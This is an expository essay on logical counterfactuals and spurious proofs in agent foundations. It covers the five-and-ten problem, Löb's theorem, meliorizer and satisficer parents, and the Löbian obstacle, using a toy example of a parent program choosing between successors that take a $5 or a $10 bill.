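# Logical counterfactuals about a successor whose source code is known

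## What it means to judge a successor by its code

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a logically determined fact, such as the output of a particular program, were different. Most counterfactuals concern things that could have happened, such as rain stopping a match. But a short program that returns 5 could not have returned 10, because its output follows from its code much as a sum follows from its terms. Logical counterfactuals arise in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good, when the agents being studied are programs. Calling an option the best compares it with the options the agent doesn't take, and a deterministic program was never going to take those. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they act on, lists logical counterfactuals among the open problems of decision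 theory.

The difficulty is especially clear when one agent builds another. The parent is the agent that writes, inspects or approves the program, and the successor is the later agent whose behaviour that program fixes. A parent that can read the successor's code can in principle deduce everything the successor will do. This makes judging the successor easy for some questions, but for others, each deduction the parent makes rules out an alternative it wanted to consider.

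### Two bills and two programs

Suppose a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and the parent can install one of two programs in the robot that will pick up a bill. The parent tries to maximize its utility U, which equals the number of dollars the robot takes.

```
S5():   return 5      (take the $5 bill)
S10():  return 10     (take the $10 bill)
U    =  the output of whichever program the parent installs
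```

It is obvious, even without a theory, that the parent should install S10. The case is therefore a useful test for methods of comparing successors, because any method that gets it wrong is flawed. The parent might ask three questions about S5.

1. What happens if I install S5?
2. What would happen if S5, with its code unchanged, took the $10?
3. Would a different program have done better?

To find out what happens if it installs S5, the parent runs S5, gets 5 and concludes that U = 5. To find out whether a different program would have done better, it also runs S10, gets 10 and compares the results. Both procedures change only which program is in the robot, not what any program outputs. Asking what would happen if S5 took the $10 requires supposing that S5() = 10. The code gives S5() = 5, and the two together imply 5 = 10.

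In ordinary English, the sentence "If the successor had taken the $10, the parent would have been $5 better off" can be read in two ways. It is true and harmless when "the successor" means whatever program the parent put in the robot, but it starts from a contradiction when "the successor" means S5. Imagining that a cosmic ray hits the robot and its hand lands on the $10 bill doesn't help. That event is possible, but in it the robot fails to execute S5.

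Jessica Taylor's essay *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* illustrates the problem with a robot that learns that its source code is "A" and then takes action X, believing that it could have taken Y. Later the robot simulates A on the observations it had at the time and necessarily gets X. If it still says that it could have taken Y, it is describing a world in which A returns Y on those same observations, which is incoherent. Taylor argues that the robot has misdescribed the alternative, because if it had taken Y, it would have had different code, say B, and would have seen B when it looked. Applied to the bills, the proposal is to ask about a different program instead of asking about S5 taking the $10. Taylor presents this as a direction for research, not a finished theory.

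A parent cannot always take that advice, because some of the checks it wants to make are on a particular program. Suppose the successor's code is long and is meant to survey the options and take the best. To verify that it does, the parent needs the values of the options the successor rejects as well as the value of the one it takes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discuss the simplest case, a program called const Low, which has the options High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always returns Low. We want to say that it would have got 3 by choosing High. They ask what that could mean, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent too. Nothing in const Low or in S5 weighs alternatives, so "it could have done better" is a complaint about whoever installed it. The complaint has more content when a program does compare options, but the code still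 determines the output just as firmly.

Another reason comes from parents that use a fallback, the behaviour an agent keeps unless it proves that another is better. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes such a parent that wants to approve a successor built on the same plan. For each observation the successor might make, the proof that approval is safe compares the action the successor takes with the action the successor's fallback would have prescribed. If the fallback is "take the $5" and the successor is S10, the comparison needs a value for S10 taking the $5, which S10 provably never does.

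Impossible suppositions may also deserve an answer. Bjerring's *On Counterpossibles* gives two examples about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, a construction that geometry rules out. It seems true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, the mathematicians of his day would have been surprised, but it seems false that sick children in the mountains of Afghanistan would have been thrilled. The standard semantics for counterfactuals, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, makes both claims trivially true because there is no possible situation in which Hobbes squares the circle. The examples are good evidence that people draw distinctions among impossible suppositions, but they don't provide the procedure a parent would need for drawing them.

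### Conditionals, proofs and Löb's theorem

The simplest candidate for such a procedure is the "if" of mathematical logic. A material conditional, written A → B, means "not A, or B". It is therefore true whenever A is false, whatever B happens to be, and a conditional that is true for this reason alone is vacuously true. S5 does not take the $10, so all of the following hold:

```
S5() = 10  →  U = 10
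S5() = 10  →  U = 0
S5() = 10  →  U = 1,000,000
```

A parent that wanted to know what S5 would gain by taking the $10 would find too many answers. If it found only the line that ends in 0, it would have a spurious proof, which is a valid argument that an option is bad that works only because nobody takes it.

Conditional probability doesn't solve the problem either, as Demski and Garrabrant note for an agent that knows its own action. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If a parent is certain that S5 will take the $5, it assigns probability zero to "S5 takes the $10". The probability of any outcome given that event is then 0/0, which is undefined.

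A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving sentences from them, and a sentence is provable in the system if some derivation ends with it. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which logicians can encode programs and their runs. It proves "S5() = 5", since the run of S5 can be written out as a derivation. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. A parent with an unsound system might install S5 after proving the false claim that S5 gets $10.

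Even in a sound system, a true sentence may have no proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes Gödel's example, a sentence of arithmetic equivalent to the claim that it has no proof in Peano Arithmetic. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this sentence, so it is true. Such sentences exist because a system this strong can express facts about its own proofs. Logicians write □C for "C is provable", which inside arithmetic is the claim that some number encodes a correct proof of C.

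One might now expect the system to prove □C → C for every sentence C. All this amounts to is the system's own soundness, taken one sentence at a time. Löb's theorem rules it out. If a sufficiently strong proof system proves "if C is provable, then C", it proves C. In symbols, and as a statement that the system can itself prove:

```
□(□C → C) → □C
```

So the system proves □C → C only when it also proves C. If C is "S10 takes the $10", Peano Arithmetic proves C, and therefore also proves □C → C. The case is different if C is "S10 takes the $5". If Peano Arithmetic proved "if there is a proof that S10 takes the $5, then S10 takes the $5", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that S10 takes the $5, which is false. A sound system therefore cannot prove this conditional, even though it is vacuously true because no such proof exists. The theorem matters to a parent both when it searches for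 proofs about what an agent will do and when it seeks a guarantee about a successor that itself acts on proofs.

### Policies and causal graphs

S5 and S10 act without observing anything, but most successors observe something first. The parent then has to judge a policy, a complete rule that gives an action for every observation the successor might receive. If the successor sees a lamp beside the bills that shows red or green, there are four possible policies: take the $5 on both colours, take the $10 on both, take the $5 on red and the $10 on green, or do the reverse. Taylor stresses in the essay that a policy is distinct from a program. "Return 10" and "return 5 + 5" are different programs with the same policy, but no program can have two policies. A parent can therefore compare whole policies without considering what a given program would do if it acted contrary to its own code.

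Instead of reasoning about the code, the parent can also draw a diagram. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the bills it is short:

```
program installed  →  bill taken  →  U
```

(These arrows stand for causation, not for the material conditional.) An intervention sets one variable directly, regardless of what normally determines it. Soares and Fallenstein describe the steps as finding the node for the action, cutting the arrows that lead into it, setting its value, and carrying the change forward through the graph. The notation is do(bill := 10). With S5 installed, this intervention cuts the arrow from the program to the bill and sets the bill to the $10, so U is 10.

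This is the first method to give the supposition about S5 one definite value, and that value matches common sense. The drawback is that S5 no longer controls the bill, even though the left node of the graph still holds S5.

### How much the parent has worked out

How far a parent has calculated determines whether it detects that it is supposing a contradiction. Let D(n) be the program that takes the $10 if the n-th digit after the point in the binary expansion of √2 is 1, and the $5 if it is 0.

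D(3) takes the $10, as a few lines of arithmetic confirm. A parent that has run D(3) knows this, so if it supposes that D(3) takes the $5, it contradicts something it already believes.

A laptop can compute D(1,000,000). A parent that has read the code but not yet run it has everything it needs to deduce the bill, but has not deduced it. Soares and Fallenstein note in a footnote that someone may have a program's full code, and every rule of inference needed to trace it, and still not know its result. Such a parent can treat both bills as possible, although one of the two possibilities is incoherent, because it cannot yet tell which.

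The parent cannot compute what D(10^100) will do by any known method, so it has to decide without knowing. It can still prove general facts, for instance that D(10^100) takes exactly one bill, so that U is at least 5. A parent is in a similar position with a successor more intelligent than itself, a case Demski and Garrabrant discuss as robust delegation.

The code determines the bill in all of these programs, and only the parent's knowledge differs. Taylor draws an awkward consequence from this. Material conditionals about an agent's options can guide it before it has worked out its own action. For a later version of the agent, or for an outsider with more computing power, the conditionals about the untaken options are vacuous. Two agents with different amounts of computing power will therefore disagree about which conditionals carry any information, and one of them will have trouble saying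 whether the other acted well. A parent with a faster computer than its successor is such an outsider. The better it knows the successor, the less useful material conditionals are to it as a standard for judging the successor's actions.

Standard Bayesian theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, as if the parent had already finished every calculation. A Bayesian parent that knows the code of D(10^100) therefore knows the bill. Demski and Garrabrant add that dropping this idealisation does not remove the problem, because a realistic agent may still happen to deduce the action it is asking about.

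### The parent is a program too

The parent has so far stood outside the puzzle, free to install either program. But it runs on code as well. Let the code be this:

```
P():  run S5 and S10; install the one that returns more
```

P is deterministic and installs S10, so when it asks "What happens if I install S5?" it supposes something false about itself, and anyone who has run P can prove it false. Soares and Fallenstein start from this problem, asking in what sense a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world could have taken other actions when it will select exactly one. Supposing that the parent installs a particular program is consistent with the successor's code but can still contradict the parent's.

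P still gets the right answer, because it never reasons about the sentence "P installs S5". It runs both programs, finds that S5() = 5 and S10() = 10, and compares these outputs using the rule that U equals the output of whichever program is in the robot. This rule treats the world as a function with a slot for a program. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can consider plugging in different agents has already divided the world into an agent and the rest, with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work".

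In the two-bill case, the parent can try either successor in the slot and leave everything else unchanged. That would not hold if someone had run P in advance and laid out the bills according to which program P was going to install. Trying S5 in the slot while leaving the bills where they are would then mean supposing that a correct prediction was wrong. A parent can also go wrong if it searches for proofs about its own choice instead of running the candidates. Once it has proved which program it will install, every material conditional about installing the other one is vacuously true. In what Demski and Garrabrant call the five-and-ten problem, an agent that reasons this way about the bills ends up with the $5.

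## Comparing successors by proof, and how a worse one gets chosen

The parent P in the last example ran both programs and compared their outputs. A parent cannot always do that, because a program may take too long to run or may wait for observations that have not come in yet, but it may still be able to prove things about the program. The most direct way to choose by proof is to search, for each option a, for a proof of "if option a, then U = n" for some specific number n, then pick the option with the highest n.

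*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes this procedure for an agent that chooses its own action. The agent is a program that can read its own source code and the code of the world, a second program that calls the agent and returns a utility. The agent checks every proof up to some maximum length, collects the theorems of the form "agent outputs a → U = n", and outputs the a paired with the largest n. With the two bills, it proves that outputting 5 gives 5 and that outputting 10 gives 10, so it outputs 10.

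It is odd that this works, because the agent never outputs 5, which makes "agent outputs 5 → U = 1,000,000" vacuously true. If the agent proved that sentence, it would take the $5. Suppose it could prove, with some length to spare, that it does not output 5. It could then also prove the sentence about the million, and since it picks the action with the largest proven payoff, it would output 5. Its proof system would have proved something false. A sound system never does that, so the agent cannot prove, with that much length to spare, that it will not take the $5.

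The agent is safe because its output depends on what it proves. Slepnev warns that an agent "will fail miserably" if it reasons the same way about a different agent, which is what a parent does when it judges a successor.

### Judging one program by the option it leaves

Suppose the parent wants to check whether S5 takes the better bill, so that it needs a value for S5 taking the $10. The material conditionals about that case are all vacuously true, and a parent that has run S5 can prove whichever it likes:

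```
1.  S5() = 5                       (run the program)
2.  not S5() = 10                  (5 is not 10)
3.  not S5() = 10, or U = 0        (adding "or ..." keeps a true sentence true)
4.  S5() = 10  →  U = 0            (the definition of →)
```

Line 3 would be equally valid if it ended with "U = 1,000,000". If the parent proves the version with 0 first, S5 seems to have chosen well, because it took $5 when the other bill was worth nothing. S5 seems to have chosen very badly if the parent proves the version with 1,000,000 first. Neither proof needs Löb's theorem, only that the parent can work out what S5 does.

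Fixing the search order makes the verdict definite but not necessarily correct. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, returns the first option that provably leads to it. The paper uses this procedure to find the best option open to const Low, the program that always returns Low. If the procedure tries Med before High, it recommends Med, because const Low provably does not return Med. This makes "const Low returns Med → the outcome is 3" provable, and 3 is the best outcome on the list.

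We can run the same test on S10, the program the parent ought to install. Let the outcomes be 10 and 5, and let the procedure try the $5 bill before the $10 bill. It starts with the outcome 10 and looks for a proof of "S10() = 5 → U = 10". It finds one, because S10 provably does not return 5, so it stops and reports that S10 should have taken the $5. If it had tried the $10 bill first, it would have found the non-vacuous theorem "S10() = 10 → U = 10" and reported that S10 chose correctly. The verdict on a good successor therefore depends on the order in which the parent lists the two bills.

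Soares and Fallenstein point out that the procedure does work when the agent being examined runs the same procedure on itself. Such an agent is protected in the same way as Slepnev's. If the system proved that the agent rejects some option, the agent would have a proof that this option leads to the best outcome, and would take it or another option with the same kind of proof. S5 and S10 lack this protection. S5, for example, returns 5 whatever the parent proves about it, so nothing prevents the parent from proving that S5 leaves the $10.

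### Choosing which program to install

A parent could instead ask what U is if it installs S5 and what U is if it installs S10, without considering the options each successor doesn't take. Neither question supposes anything contrary to the successor's code. The parent is now reasoning about its own choice, so one might hope that the protection comes back.

But Slepnev's agent reads every proof up to its limit and goes for the largest number in any of them. A parent that acts on a single comparison gives that up. Here is such a parent, adapted from the agent in Demski and Garrabrant's treatment of the five-and-ten problem:

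```
P2():  search, up to a length limit, for proofs of sentences of the form
           "(install S5 → U = x)  and  (install S10 → U = y)"
       if one of them has x > y:   install S5
       otherwise:                  install S10
```

The correct values for the blanks are x = 5 and y = 10, so we'd expect the search to find nothing with x > y and P2 to install S10. Now suppose that a particular sentence, C, has a proof.

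```
C:   (install S5 → U = 5)  and  (install S10 → U = 1)

1.  Suppose C has a proof within the length limit.
2.  P2 finds a proof with x > y.              (5 is more than 1)
3.  P2 installs S5.                           (P2's code)
4.  U = 5, so "install S5 → U = 5" is true.   (S5 returns 5)
5.  P2 does not install S10.                  (it installs only one program)
6.  "install S10 → U = 1" is true, vacuously.
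7.  C is true.
```

So if C is provable, C is true. The steps use only the code of P2 and S5, and the proof system can carry them out. It therefore proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C. P2 finds a proof, installs S5 and gets $5.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, stresses that the theorem's premise is about what the system proves about itself, not what we believe about it from outside. This is why P2's access to its own code matters. An observer who argued from line 1 to line 7 on paper would have shown only that a proof of C would be self-fulfilling, but once the system can make the argument itself, a proof of C exists.

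The 1 in C could be any number below 5, but the design of P2 matters. P2 chooses S5 if it finds a proof and S10 if it finds none, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that in their version this asymmetry alone tips the agent towards the $5.

C would be true if it had a proof, and it does have one, although most people first guess that nothing could supply it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes a similar puzzle. Two copies of a program called FairBot play a game in which both do well if both cooperate, and each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. They cooperate if the search is long enough, although it seems that each must wait for the other until the search runs out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them got it wrong at first. The self-fulfilling proof helps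 the FairBots because it leads them to an outcome in which both do well, whereas P2's leaves it worse off by making it drop the better program.

Readers have also objected that the argument needs more than a sound system can deliver. One commenter on *pitfalls with proofs*, an online explainer of the problem, argues that the agent would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this strength. The commenter adds that a system which proves □P → P for every sentence P is inconsistent. Both statements about logic are correct, but neither is an obstacle for P2. P2 needs only □C → C, which lines 1 to 7 establish without assuming that the system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, P2 would still find a proof with x > y and install S5.

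### Proof length and search order

"Provable" in Löb's theorem means provable by a proof of any length, but P2 only searches for proofs up to a length limit. Critch proved a version of the theorem for bounded proofs. Let p(k) be a sentence for each number k, and suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, where f grows fast enough. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. As a result, when P2's limit is very small, it finds no proofs and installs S10, which is correct. When the limit is large enough, it installs S5, so a faster computer can only make its choice worse.

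Nobody has calculated where the threshold lies for a real proof search, although the failure is established for idealised ones. Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of C may need, given a proof of □C → C of a certain length. We could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to work out how much searching makes a design like P2 dangerous. Levine adds that one of the conditions of Critch's theorem still has to be established for any specific proof system.

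Search order makes no difference to P2, since any proof with x > y makes it install S5. Other designs are more sensitive to order. In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies an agent that, for each option, goes through the possible values of U in a fixed order and records the first value for which it can prove "option → U = value". It then takes the option with the highest recorded value. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Slepnev's agent was meant to make precise.) To set proof length aside, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence is provable.

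The Löb argument against this agent starts by assuming that the agent provably installs S5. Then it provably doesn't install S10, so "install S10 → U = 0" has a proof. The argument continues only if the agent finds that proof before it gets to "install S10 → U = 10", and the system can prove that it will. Benson-Tilsen notes that the steps from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it" require knowledge of the search order. These steps can't always be available, because if they were, the same argument with the two programs swapped would prove that the agent installs S10, and the system would be inconsistent.

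Benson-Tilsen's main theorem gives the agent's choice as a function of the true values and of the value it tries first for each option. Applied to our two programs, it says that the parent installs S5 exactly when the first value it tries for S10 is below 5 and also below the first value it tries for S5. If the only possible values are 0, 5 and 10, there are nine cases:

| First value tried for S5 | S10 starts at 0 | S10 starts at 5 | S10 starts at 10 |
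|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | installs S10 | installs S10 | installs S10 |
| 5 | installs S5 | installs S10 | installs S10 |
| 10 | installs S5 | installs S10 | installs S10 |

In the top left case, which is the strangest, the parent tries 0 first for both programs and makes the right choice, but it first records a spurious value of 0 for S5. The design breaks ties in favour of the later option, here S10, which is enough to set off a Löb argument against S5. A parent can therefore choose well for a bad reason, and an observer who looked only at its choices wouldn't notice.

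Having the parent look at short proofs first works when the successors' consequences are simple. It works with the bills, as Demski and Garrabrant note, because the proofs that S5 gives 5 and S10 gives 10 are very short. But suppose that the robot pays the money into an account, and that U is the balance after thirty years of complicated charges and interest. A genuine proof about S10 then has to account for all the charges and interest. A spurious proof only has to establish that the parent doesn't install S10, so its length barely changes. The more complicated the consequences of the better successor, the more likely the parent is to find the spurious proof first.

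Short proofs can mislead even when the system can't prove that an option won't be taken. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured a connection between proof length and genuine logical counterfactuals. In response, *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent with two options. Option 2 gives 5. Option 1 gives 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes option 1 if Peano Arithmetic proves "option 1 → U = 10", and otherwise takes option 2.

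Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so we'd like to say that option 1 would have given 10. Yet Peano Arithmetic proves "option 1 → U = 0". If the agent takes option 1, then Peano Arithmetic has proved "option 1 → U = 10". It also proves that the agent takes option 1, so it proves that U = 10 and therefore that it is itself consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must then be inconsistent, in which case option 1 gives 0. The agent therefore takes option 2 and gets 5. The proof never uses "the agent does not take option 1" as a step, so a parent that screened out proofs with that step would still accept this one.

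### A proof supplied by someone else

The arguments so far establish that a bad proof exists and that a certain kind of search will reach it. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, built a complete example in which one can see the bad proof being made and used. It formalises a worry that Benja Fallenstein had raised first. The agent in it doesn't search for proofs. It receives one, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. Translated to our two programs, the construction looks like this:

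```
Parent(p):  if p is a valid proof that some option gives u
            and that not taking it gives at most u:   take that option
            otherwise:                                decide some other way

X:          if the parent installs S5 then U = 5,
            and if it does not install S5 then U ≤ 5

Q():        go through all proofs; return the first proof of X
```

The parent gets its proof from Q. In Slepnev's first draft, the agent received a fixed proof p. But p would then have to describe what the agent does when given p, so it would have to contain its own text, which no proof is long enough to do. X avoids this problem by referring to the program Q instead of the proof's text. X and Q refer to each other by quining, a standard technique that lets programs refer to their own source code.

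A reader of the code would call the second half of X false, since not installing S5 means installing S10 and getting 10. But suppose X has a proof. Q goes through all proofs, so it finds one and passes it to the parent, which checks it, finds no mistake and installs S5. Then U = 5, which makes the first half of X true, and the second half is vacuously true because the parent did install S5. So if X is provable, X is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X. Q returns that proof, and the parent installs S5 and gets $5.

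Checking the proof more carefully wouldn't help the parent, because the proof has no errors. In the discussion under the post, Vladimir Nesov attributes the problem to Q ignoring natural proofs and accepting only a spurious one. If the maker of S5 wrote Q, the maker could easily arrange this without lying, and could let the parent verify every line.

Slepnev thinks such a Q could also arise by accident. Adding a long computation to the branch that returns 10 lengthens the natural proof but leaves the spurious one about as short as before, so a search that favours options with shorter proofs may return the spurious one. The thread contains no example in which an ordinary search, taking proofs strictly in order of length, provably fails. A commenter called gRR tried several times to construct one. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, replied that one cannot infer "if this sentence is provable, it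 is true" from the code when the agent might find a different proof earlier. gRR wanted to rule out the earlier proof by assuming that the proof system was sound, but the agent is not entitled to assume this. So the worry about consistency has some force here, although it had none against P2.

### Keeping a fallback

These problems may seem to come from requiring the parent to choose the best successor. To do that, it must put a value on every alternative, and few real agents could prove that any choice is optimal. A less demanding parent uses the successor it already has as a fallback. This appears safe, since the worst likely outcome seems to be that the parent overlooks an improvement.

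Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* shows that an agent that compares options by proof can choose the worse one. The two-page note came out of a December 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. It calls such agents "meliorizers". A meliorizer takes its fallback unless, within a time limit, it finds proofs of "alternative → U = m" and "fallback → U = n" with m greater than n. Suppose the fallback is the $10 and the alternative is the $5. The agent proves "alternative → U = 5" and "fallback → U = 1", so it takes the $5. The second statement is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the fallback.

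These are the numbers in C. P2 is a meliorizer, meaning it installs S10 unless it has a proof that S5 is better. This rule only prevents switching without a proof, so it did not stop P2 from installing S5 once P2 had one.

The loss also has no upper limit, because lines 1 to 7 don't use the value S10 returns. If S10 were replaced with a program that earns a million dollars, the parent could use the same derivation to prove that this fallback is worth 1, and would trade it for S5. The rule is harmless when the fallback is S5 and the only alternative is S10, because a spurious proof can at most make the parent install the better program. The danger is therefore greatest for a parent that already has a good successor, and that parent has the most reason to want a cautious rule.

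An agent that compares options must assign a value to one it ends up not taking, and a spurious proof can supply that value. Fallenstein observes that an agent avoids this problem if it only looks for a proof that the action it takes reaches a fixed goal, such as U ≥ 7.

### A successor that compares by proof

The parent may also meet this rule from the other side, in the code of a successor. Let M be a candidate that stands in front of the bills and works as follows:

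```
M():  search, up to a length limit, for proofs of sentences of the form
          "(M() = 5 → U = x)  and  (M() = 10 → U = y)"
      if one of them has x > y:   return 5
      otherwise:                  return 10
```

If M's search is long enough, M takes the $5 by the same derivation as before, even if its parent has proved that M will never act on a false theorem. The parent can prove this if, for example, M's proof system is Peano Arithmetic and the parent reasons in set theory, which is strong enough to prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound. M still seems easy to approve, because it starts from the right bill and leaves it only for a proven improvement.

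Soundness guarantees a correct prediction only for the option M takes. The premise "M() = 5" is true, so the conclusion must also be true, and M gets the $5 it expected. "M() = 10 → U = 1" is true because M leaves the $10, and it would be equally true with any other number in place of 1. A parent that audited M's records line by line would find only valid steps and true conclusions, even though M's choice cost it $5.

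If the parent then checks M's choice with material conditionals of its own, it can make things worse, because the check seems to confirm M's reasoning independently. The parent can work out that M returns 5, and from this it can prove "M() = 10 → U = 1", just as it could prove that S5 would get nothing for the $10. This proof is not evidence about M, since with a different search order the parent might have proved "M() = 10 → U = 1,000,000" and condemned M instead.

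An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can still make a bad choice based on true statements. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined an agent that uses a reasoning module to assign probabilities to various conditionals and then maximizes expected utility. Option 1 would give 1,000 and option 2 would give 5, but the module assigns 99% to each of the conditionals "option 1 → U = 1" and "option 2 → U = 5". The agent takes option 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, so the module would score very well on a test of how little probability it gives to falsehoods.

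Experience may not reveal the mistake either. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that has marked an action as bad stops taking it, so it may never get the feedback that would correct its judgment. M could face the bills every day for a year and collect $5 each time, as predicted, without ever seeing what happens when it takes the $10. The parent can still catch the error by running M and S10 and comparing 5 with 10.

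## Accepting a successor on a proof that it reaches a goal

P2 and M went wrong because each needed a value for an option it was about to reject. An agent doesn't need that value if it only checks whether an option is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) uses this approach. Its agent takes an action a only if it has found a proof of "a → G", where G states that the agent's goal is achieved. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a design that "tiles", meaning that an agent with this design will approve successors that share it, which will approve further such successors, and so on.

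Here is a parent of this kind, with the goal U ≥ 7:

```
P3():  search, up to a length limit, for a proof of
           "install S5 → U ≥ 7"   or   "install S10 → U ≥ 7"
       at the first proof found:   install the program it is about
       if there is none:           install nothing
```

P3 finds the ordinary proof that S10 returns 10, which is at least 7. If it first found a proof of "install S5 → U ≥ 7", it would install S5, making the first part of the conditional true, but U would be 5. The conditional would then be false, so in a sound proof system this proof never comes first. Fallenstein explains that the criterion avoids the five-and-ten problem because the agent relies only on a conditional whose first part is true.

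Spurious proofs about S5 still exist. P3 provably doesn't install S5, so "install S5 → U ≥ 7" is provable, but P3 finds the proof about S10 first and acts on it. The Löb argument that trapped P2 doesn't work here either, because it needed a sentence that P2 would make true by acting on it, and P3 would make "install S5 → U ≥ 7" false if it installed S5.

### Choosing the threshold

Fallenstein calls this kind of agent a satisficer because it looks for an option above a fixed level rather than the best one. How well it does depends on that level.

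| Goal | Programs that reach it | What P3 does |
|---|---|---|
| U ≥ 4 | S5 and S10 | installs whichever it finds a proof about first |
| U ≥ 7 | S10 | installs S10 |
| U ≥ 12 | neither | installs nothing |

With the goal U ≥ 4, P3 may end up with the $5, just as P2 did, but P3's reasoning contains nothing vacuous, and $5 meets its designer's requirement of at least $4. The threshold also limits the possible loss, because a sound P3 that installs anything gets at least the amount in its goal, whereas P2 could trade away a program worth a million dollars.

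To choose a good threshold, the designer has to know roughly what the best successor earns. The designer can avoid this by having the parent search for a program that provably gives U ≥ 12, then U ≥ 11, then U ≥ 10, and install the first it finds, which is S10. This is Soares and Fallenstein's best-to-worst search, which works when an agent applies it to its own choice. The parent can still miss the better program if the proof about S10 is longer than the limit. A longer search fixes that mistake, whereas searching longer caused the problem with P2. If the parent instead has to beat its fallback, it needs a value for the fallback, which reintroduces the vacuous conditionals.

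### A successor that acts on its own proofs

P3 can trace S5 and S10 in one line each. The criterion is harder to apply when the parent cannot list what the successor will do.

Suppose that the robot will face an endless supply of sealed envelopes. Each has a program printed on it and contains as many dollars as that program returns. The goal G is that every envelope the robot takes contains at least $7. Let φ(e) be the sentence "envelope e contains at least $7". The candidate successor is T:

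```
T:   go through all proofs, one after another, without end
     whenever a proof ends in φ(e) for some envelope e:   take e
```

Like P3, T takes an envelope only after proving that doing so meets the goal. A successor that ran each printed program to the end would be easier to approve, but some programs would run for longer than the age of the universe, and T can instead use short proofs of what those programs return.

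The parent uses the same proof system as T and needs to prove "install T → G". It cannot check every envelope, so it tries a general argument:

```
1.  T takes e → □φ(e)         (T's code)
2.  □φ(e) → φ(e)              (what the system proves is true)
3.  T takes e → φ(e)          (from 1 and 2)
4.  install T → G             (because 3 holds for every e)
```

Line 2 is the problem because, by Löb's theorem, the system proves □φ(e) → φ(e) for an envelope e only if it also proves φ(e). To get line 2 for an envelope, the parent must therefore be able to prove that the envelope contains at least $7, which is the work it was meant to hand over.

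For an envelope marked "return 5", the parent can easily prove that φ(e) is false. If it also had line 2, it could conclude that φ(e) has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the parent would have shown that its own system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The parent therefore cannot prove that T will leave an envelope alone, even when the label shows that it contains only $5.

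A cleverer argument won't help, because G implies that T leaves that envelope. Suppose the parent found a proof of "install T → G" and acted on it. The system could then prove that the parent installs T by tracing the parent's run. It would therefore prove G and its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. A parent with a consistent system therefore never approves T by this criterion, even though T never takes a bad envelope if the system is sound.

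The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent proof system cannot in general prove that a successor's equally strong system is sound. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

### Ever weaker successors

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but a stronger system can prove line 2 for a weaker one. Let PA₀ be Peano Arithmetic. Let PA₁ be PA₀ with added axioms stating that whatever PA₀ proves is true, let PA₂ add the same for PA₁, and so on. A parent that uses PA₃ can then start a chain of approvals:

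```
parent, using PA₃           approves a successor that uses PA₂
successor, using PA₂        approves a successor that uses PA₁
next successor, using PA₁   approves a successor that uses PA₀
last successor, using PA₀   needs something weaker than Peano Arithmetic
```

Each generation can prove less than the one before. For example, the parent can prove that PA₂ is consistent, but the successor that uses PA₂ cannot. The designer also has to decide at the start how many generations the chain will have before it reaches Peano Arithmetic. It is even harder for a parent to build a successor with a stronger proof system than its own, since the stronger system proves everything the parent's does and more.

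Löb's theorem underlies both this obstacle and the failure of P2, but they are separate problems. P3 avoids the five-and-ten problem because it makes no comparisons, yet it cannot approve T. The parent of M had no Löbian obstacle because it could prove that M's proof system was sound, but M still took the $5. A better account of trust between proof systems would not help M work out what the $10 was worth, and a better account of untaken options would not give the parent line 2.

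### Acting on something weaker than a proof

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver responds to the obstacle by changing what the parent must prove before it acts. He begins with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved some sentence A, and the machine could act if it had A. But from the report it can conclude only that A is provable (□A). To get A, it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it can already conclude that the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant if the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

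Weaver shows that the obvious repair, letting □A license any action that A licenses, is not enough. The machine might prove "A or □A" without proving either A or □A, a case he credits to Cameron Freer. It ought to be able to act, since A should be true either way, but the repaired rule does not let it.

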